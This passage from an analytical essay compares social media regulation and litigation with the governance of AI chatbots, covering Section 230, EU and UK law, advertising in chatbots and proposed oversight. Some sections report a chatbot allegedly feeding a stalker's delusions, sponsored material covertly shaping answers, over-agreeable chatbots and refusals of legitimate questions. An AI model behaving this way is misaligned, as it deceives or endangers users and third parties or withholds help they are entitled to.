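Meta has generally obeyed the Oversight Board's binding decisions, which require little sacrifice, but it has been less willing to follow advice that would upset a powerful user. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but didn't suspend his accounts.

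### New owners, new politics

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. Within about two months, the company had dismissed roughly half its staff, stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about Covid-19, begun restoring suspended accounts and dissolved its council of outside safety advisers. It didn't need anyone's permission to make these changes. Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than before it, although they couldn't attribute the increase to any one change.

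Many advertisers left, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Klonick's account implies that such a loss would force a company to restore its rules. But Musk had taken the company private and controlled it, so no public shareholders could object, and he was willing to bear the loss.

Meta reversed its approach without a change of owner. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before President Trump took office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Users would write notes on misleading posts instead, and Meta would publish a note only if people who usually disagreed rated it helpful. Meta also relaxed its rules on hate speech, for example letting users describe gay and transgender people as mentally ill. It stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and waited for users to report them.

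Zuckerberg said that the old system had made too many mistakes and removed too much legitimate debate. His criticism had some merit. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the end of 2024 and early 2025, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common. These are Meta's own measurements, and some are hard to interpret because posts allowed under the relaxed rules no longer count as violations. Zuckerberg also cited the election as a cultural turning point. Trump, who had threatened to jail him a few months earlier, said that Meta had "probably" changed course because of his threats.

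The Oversight Board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The board can make binding decisions only about individual posts, so it couldn't stop Meta from rewriting the policy used to judge them.

### What researchers can no longer see

Outsiders also lost much of their ability to measure the effects. Journalists and academics had used CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its data sometimes embarrassed the company, notably when a reporter used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links, many of them from right-wing commentators. Facebook objected that the lists counted reactions and comments rather than how many people had seen a post.

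Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data CrowdTangle lacked, such as how often people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify. Twitter had already ended free access to its data in 2023 and offered large datasets at prices few universities could afford. When a platform relaxes its rules and restricts its data at around the same time, it is much harder for anyone to show the effects of the new rules.

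### Legal duties in Europe and Britain

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied since August 2023 to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It mostly leaves the definition of illegal speech to other laws, and companies still write their own rules for legal speech. But they have to publish those rules, apply them fairly, explain removals and hear appeals. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give qualified researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

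Enforcement has been slow. By December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two were the online shops AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million). The only social network was X, which was fined €120 million in December 2025 for using misleading verification badges, keeping a poor archive of its advertisements and obstructing researchers. The Commission tells critics that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

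The EU has won some changes without a fine. On 30 November 2026, Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People whose posts Meta removes will be able to explain in writing why the posts are allowed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta has four months to make the changes.

Three days later, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on fraudulent advertisements, many of which use AI-generated images of famous people to promote fake investments. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had named this risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk stayed largely the same. Requiring a company to assess a risk evidently doesn't ensure that the company reduces it. Meta also has a financial reason to be lenient,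 since it earns money from the advertisements. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It doesn't disclose how many it missed, so these figures don't show how much of the problem remains. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

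Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 takes a similar approach. Its regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Since July 2025, they have also had to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide or eating disorders. An earlier draft would also have made the largest platforms address some content that is legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped that part after complaints that it threatened free speech, and instead required the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently. A company can therefore reduce its obligations to adults by writing looser terms.

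Ofcom issued its first fines to small companies. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, but 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in the United States.

### Suing over design and deception

American legislators have barely changed Section 230, but lawyers have found two main ways around it. They argue that a platform's own design caused the harm, regardless of what users posted, or they sue over what the company said about itself.

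The design argument succeeded in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Plaintiffs in these cases blame features like automatic playback and endless scrolling for compulsive use. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because the woman was addicted to other people's content (Varona (2026), in *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*), but the judge refused to overturn the verdict. In April, Massachusetts's highest court allowed the state's design claims against Instagram to proceed.

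Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that these lawsuits relabel editorial decisions as product defects. The objection is serious because endless scrolling would harm nobody without interesting content. But a company can change how long a video feed runs without removing any videos, so design and content are at least partly separate.

Recommendations are harder to classify. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok could be liable for recommending dangerous videos to a child, because the recommendation was the company's own conduct. Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about a mass shooter whom Facebook's recommendations had allegedly radicalised. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* notes that, until the Supreme Court settles the question, the result may depend on where a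 victim sues.

On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't give companies immunity from being sued. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case must now wait until the case ends to appeal. The writer Mike Masnick argues that quick dismissal was the law's main benefit. Unlike Meta, a small website may settle a weak claim because it can't afford a trial.

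Meta faced thousands of such claims. Sixteen days later, during a trial in Oakland, it settled with nearly all the states. News reports put the maximum payment at between $16.7 billion and $18 billion, and a court still has to approve the deal. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general.

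Some of the settlement terms depend on Meta's competitors. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the daily limit will fall to one hour and Meta will pay more. Meta evidently feared that teenagers would move to another app. Eunews (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had protected children faster than the European Commission, which had reached only preliminary findings on addictive design.

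The biggest penalty so far is for deception. New Mexico sued Meta after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. In September 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders about privacy, misinformation and hate speech were misleading. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when an app misused their data but deliberately did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

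The jury counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each statement reached. At up to $5,000 per violation, that supported a penalty of $219 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion in October. The reduced penalty equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, in a case brought by a state with about two million people. Meta is appealing and calls the case an attempt to tax speech. An appeals court may well reduce the penalty, since Meta argues that the state never proved any consumer was misled.

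Companies still win many cases. On 23 November New York's highest court voted four to three to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports that the majority held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the design of platforms run by Meta, YouTube and several other companies made the shooting reasonably foreseeable. The majority didn't decide whether Section 230 protected those companies.

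The law has changed least for people who object to a removal. In October, the appeals court that had ruled against Meta in August held that Section 230 protected the company when it cancelled a Canadian news site's account (Konnath (2026), in *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*). A European publisher in the same position could demand reasons from Meta and take the dispute to an independent body, although that body's decision wouldn't bind the company.

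## Where does the comparison between AI and social media hold?

Chatbots and social networks both show people material that a private company has decided to allow. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares them on 21 features and finds 12 in common. For example, both learn a user's preferences over time, and both make decisions in ways users can't see. Appel concludes that they differ mostly in degree. That seems right for disputes over political bias or teenagers' safety. But the paper concentrates on content, and some of the gravest risks from AI come from what a model can help people do.

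| | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the content | Mostly users | The company's model, at a user's request |
| Who pays | Mostly advertisers | Mostly businesses and subscribers, and increasingly advertisers |
| Liability in the United States | Section 230 usually protects a platform from claims over users' posts | Section 230 probably doesn't cover text that a model composes |
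| What outsiders can see | Public posts, but not private messages or other people's feeds | Answers to their own questions, but not other people's conversations |
| Cost of switching | High, because friends and followers stay behind | Low for casual users, higher for a business that has built products on one model |
| Leading firms | A few | A few, with Chinese rivals close behind |
| Open alternatives | Available, but most people's friends don't use them | Open-weight models, a few months behind the best closed ones |
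| Largest plausible harm | Mass violence that posts help to incite | A catastrophe such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen |
| Governments' leverage | Fines, lawsuits and blocking | The same, plus military contracts and control over chip exports |

AI companies have already repeated several habits of social media platforms. They write private rules for the public. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) contrasts the three-page use policy for Meta's AI with the roughly 80 pages of rules for its social networks. They also enforce their rules unevenly, if true, as a California plaintiff alleges, that OpenAI's staff reopened a dangerous user's account a day after its safety system closed it. Companies pay for their own oversight, as the signatories of the White House accord will when they hire auditors. They go back on commitments, as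 Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders also depend on company data, which is why METR could publish only part of what it learned at Anthropic.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words?

A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to Section 230's protection than a platform does, because its own model writes the answer rather than another user. The company could argue that the answer derives from other people's writing in the training data, but Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* considers that argument hard to sustain when the model writes something new. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treated the question as open in August 2026, although one court had held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI only to moderate users' posts.

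Two rulings from 24 March 2026, both about scam advertisements on Facebook for Chinese penny stocks, show that a company's legal protection can depend on whether it wrote the words. In one case the plaintiffs blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the advertisements, and Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 protected the company. In the other they alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the same judge refused to apply the protection. If a scammer asked the tool for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns, it might add its own line about "living paycheck to paycheck", which the judge regarded as Meta's creation. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the creator of a false advertisement can be liable without knowing about the fraud, whereas a company that only helped is liable only if it knew.

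The plaintiffs lost anyway. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the judge dismissed the second case in June. If Meta had made the false statements, the claim was really one of securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Two similar suits failed in July. Even when Section 230 doesn't block a suit, the plaintiff can still lose on other grounds.

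Courts have disagreed about whether companies are responsible for false statements their AI generates. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT made false claims about a man named Walters. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it hadn't been negligent. A Munich court took nearly the opposite view in June 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. The ruling was a temporary injunction,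 and Google said in June that it wasn't final.

In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google because its earlier chatbot, Bard, had falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation law at this stage, though she called the dispute "a new frontier". The Georgia approach rewards a company for adding disclaimers and trying to prevent errors, while the Munich approach gives it more reason to get the answer right.

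Other plaintiffs say that a chatbot's design led users to harm themselves or others. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character Technologies over her son's suicide, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court will review that ruling. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the company hadn't invoked Section 230, which he took as a sign that it doubted the defence would work. The company relied on the First Amendment instead, and courts have yet to decide whether a model's output counts as speech.

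OpenAI is testing other defences in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If ChatGPT isn't a product, the victims can't use product liability law against OpenAI. One victim's widow argues that free speech doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On 25 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended suits also (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

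Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they share human values. That would be an extraordinary use of consumer protection and nuisance law, and a court may well refuse.

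AI companies have faced serious lawsuits much earlier than social media platforms did. Facebook was 22 years old when a jury found Meta negligent over Instagram's design, whereas families began suing chatbot makers within two years of ChatGPT's launch. Legislators could still limit AI companies' liability. Marcus, a harsh critic of OpenAI, writes in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* that the company has supported an Illinois bill that would shield AI developers from liability for some disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people.

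There is a reasonable case for some protection. Miers, a specialist quoted in Reason, says it's hard to blame a company that took sensible precautions when a user deliberately got around them. But a rule for that situation could be much narrower than Section 230.

### Harm in private

Dangerous chatbot conversations are harder for outsiders to report than social media posts that incite violence, because most have only one human participant and a person they endanger may not know about them. In a California lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces her allegations. She says that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and closed his account. The next day an employee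 reviewed the closure, decided it was a mistake and reopened the account. The woman reported him to OpenAI that November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January. These are allegations, but only OpenAI could have seen the warning signs in his conversations.

Moderation is also harder to see in chatbots than on social media. When Facebook deletes a post, its author can tell, but Appel notes that a chatbot's users may not realise the model has withheld something.

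Chatbots are easier for outsiders to study than social media in one respect. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times and count the answers, but can't look into a thousand strangers' Facebook feeds. Repeated questioning is a good way to detect a political slant, but a poor way to learn how a model behaves after weeks of conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality.

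### Customers, rivals and downloads

An advertiser mainly buys attention, and a false post can hold people's attention as well as a true one. A hospital that builds a service on an AI model has to deal with the model's mistakes. The hospital can test the model, require reliability in the contract and switch to a rival. Business customers therefore have a kind of influence that Facebook's users never had, although these customers mostly use it to protect themselves.

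Ordinary users can switch easily too. Someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, while a chatbot user can put the same question to a competitor, at worst losing a chatbot that remembers months of personal details. Easy switching lets users leave over unreliable answers, but also over refusals that annoy them, so it doesn't consistently reward caution. The number of firms may matter less than people assume. Social media has competition as well, and in November 2025 Meta defeated a federal claim that it held a monopoly in social networking (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*).

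Open models are a much bigger difference. A platform can delete a post years after someone uploaded it, but nobody can moderate a model that people have already downloaded. Indonesia and Malaysia banned xAI's chatbot Grok after it produced sexualised images of women and children, according to Just Security. A ban can more or less work on a service that runs on the company's own computers, but it doesn't affect an open-weight image generator on someone's laptop.

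A single failure can also be enough to cause some AI harms, so a removal rate that would be excellent for a platform could be a terrible safety standard for an AI company. A platform that catches 99% of harassing posts prevents most of the harassment. But suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model to help them make a biological weapon. If its safeguards stop 990 of them and each of the other ten has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

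Most AI harms, such as insults and bad medical advice, add up one at a time, much as bad posts do, so the platforms' experience is directly relevant to them. Social media's worst harms were also severe. Carozza and Nossel recall Meta's admission that people had used its platform to incite violence against Myanmar's Rohingya minority.

Governments have more leverage over AI companies than they had over Facebook in its early years, because they are large customers and can restrict exports of the chips that AI needs. But they don't necessarily use that leverage to make companies more cautious. The Pentagon, for example, used its purchasing power to demand fewer limits on Claude.

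### Advertising as a test

If AI companies come to depend on advertising, their incentives should move closer to those of social media platforms. In 2024 Sam Altman described advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. The company began showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free and low-cost users in February 2026 and had extended them to eight countries by the summer. Williamson (2026), in *Q2 2026 Was The Quarter AI Media Started To Scale*, quotes OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, as saying "We are clearly in the advertising business now." In June, 26% of ChatGPT conversations in the United States contained advertisements, up from 14% in May, according to Similarweb data in Sostav's *26% ответов ChatGPT содержат рекламу*.

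Other companies began showing ads earlier. Microsoft has run ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023, and the AI search engine Perplexity began testing them in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. Google shows ads in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Southern (2026) reported in November, in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, that these ads clustered in clothing and electronics.

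As of February, Google had repeatedly denied wanting ads in its Gemini chatbot. The distinction between Gemini and AI Mode is rather thin, since someone who asks either one to recommend a tent gets an answer written by Google's AI. Anthropic mocked OpenAI's advertising plans in a Super Bowl commercial and said that Claude would stay ad-free. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to target ads on its social networks, so a chatbot can serve an advertising business without showing ads itself.

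Digiday's *As OpenAI gears up to launch ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers, show none to users under 18 and place none beside sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI also promised that advertisements wouldn't change ChatGPT's answers and that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers. Anyone can check whether an advertisement is labeled, but it is much harder to check whether a sponsor has influenced an answer.

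Wu and Bao (2025) distinguish static from generative advertisements in *Advertising in AI systems*. A static advertisement appears beside the answer without changing it, which is the format OpenAI promised. With a generative advertisement, the model takes sponsored material into account as it writes. If a user asks for the best running shoes under $100, a new shoe company could pay for the model to discuss its product alongside established brands. A coding assistant could likewise recommend commercial software when a free program would be enough.

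Wu and Bao propose that an answer with advertising should keep at least a minimum share of its usefulness:

U(with advertising) ≥ α × U(without advertising)

Here U measures how useful the answer is, and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If α is 0.9, a company could make every answer 10% less useful and still comply. Whoever chooses α decides how much usefulness users may lose, and a company that sells advertisements would prefer a low figure. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, an auditor would also need many answers to the same questions with the sponsored material switched on and off, and only the company can switch it. Companies also train models partly on users' reactions, so if they don't mark the sponsored answers in that data, the model may go on favouring the product after the contract ends.

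Users may not notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and found that this changed some measures of answer quality. The 179 participants in their experiment struggled to spot the advertisements and gave higher ratings to answers with unlabelled ones. Once they knew about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative. The study suggests that high user ratings wouldn't reveal whether OpenAI had broken its promise, though it used a purpose-built chatbot and so is no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

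Advertising also rewards long conversations. In the Similarweb data, about two-thirds of ChatGPT's advertisements appeared after the user's second message or later, so a user who keeps talking gives OpenAI more chances to show them. Social media companies have the same reason to offer endless scrolling. However, the stalking case in California concerns events in 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, so subscriptions and competition for users may encourage a company to make its chatbot too agreeable even without advertising. The advertising incentive is strongest for companies with hundreds of millions of free users and much weaker for those that sell mainly to businesses.

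### Which borrowed proposals would work?

Carozza and Nossel want people to be able to object to false or harmful output, get a reply and reach a human in severe cases. That would work for AI, but the right to object has to extend to people who aren't users. In the California case, a human reviewed the closed account, but the alleged victim had no part in that review. Corrections are also harder for AI than for a platform, because Facebook can delete a false post, but a model may later repeat a false claim in different words. A company can filter every answer that mentions the person, but that may also block true statements, and the company can't correct copies of an open-weight model.

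Independent boards would need more redesign. Carozza and Nossel sit on Meta's Oversight Board, and a founding member wrote Just Security's essay, so all three have reason to view the board favorably. A similar board for AI would be poorly suited to judging individual conversations, which are private and far too numerous. It would do more good by reviewing model specifications and usage policies before they take effect, because one rule can shape millions of answers. To reduce catastrophic risks, it would need the power to delay a model's release, and Meta has never given its board a comparable power.

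A purely advisory group is easier to set up but also easier to ignore. Carozza and Nossel note that OpenAI's mental health council was "non-binding" and that all but one of its members were based in North America, although people in more than 150 countries could use OpenAI's products. Just Security suggests that an oversight board should report to a company's directors and, through them, to its shareholders. At Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the ordinary votes, such a report would probably do more to embarrass management than to constrain it.

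AI companies' transparency reports need different numbers from those of social media platforms. Platforms count the posts they remove, but a million refusals by a chatbot could mean that its safeguards work or that it refuses legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about doses. A useful report would estimate from samples how often the chatbot refuses legitimate requests and how often it answers harmful ones. It would also list serious incidents and disclose how often staff reopen accounts that the safety system has closed. Someone outside the company would have to check the report. Appel cites scholars who want to adapt the EU's platform law, which already requires audits, to cover generative AI.

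The comparison between AI and social media holds best for researchers' access. Drawing on the platforms' failures, Appel recommends programmes with enough staff and money, lasting access, the right to publish and protection for users' privacy. For AI, lasting access should include old versions of a model, because nobody can repeat a test on a model the company has withdrawn. Users could also donate their conversations, which would make researchers less dependent on the company, though volunteers may not be typical users.

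Appel also supports "safe harbours", legal protections for researchers who study a system in good faith. These protections may matter even more for AI than for social media, because testing a model's safeguards can break the company's usage policy.

Appel also suggests letting users set more of the rules themselves. That suits a chatbot's tone or the range of political views it presents. It can't work for rules against helping people build weapons, because anyone who wanted to build one would choose the loosest setting.
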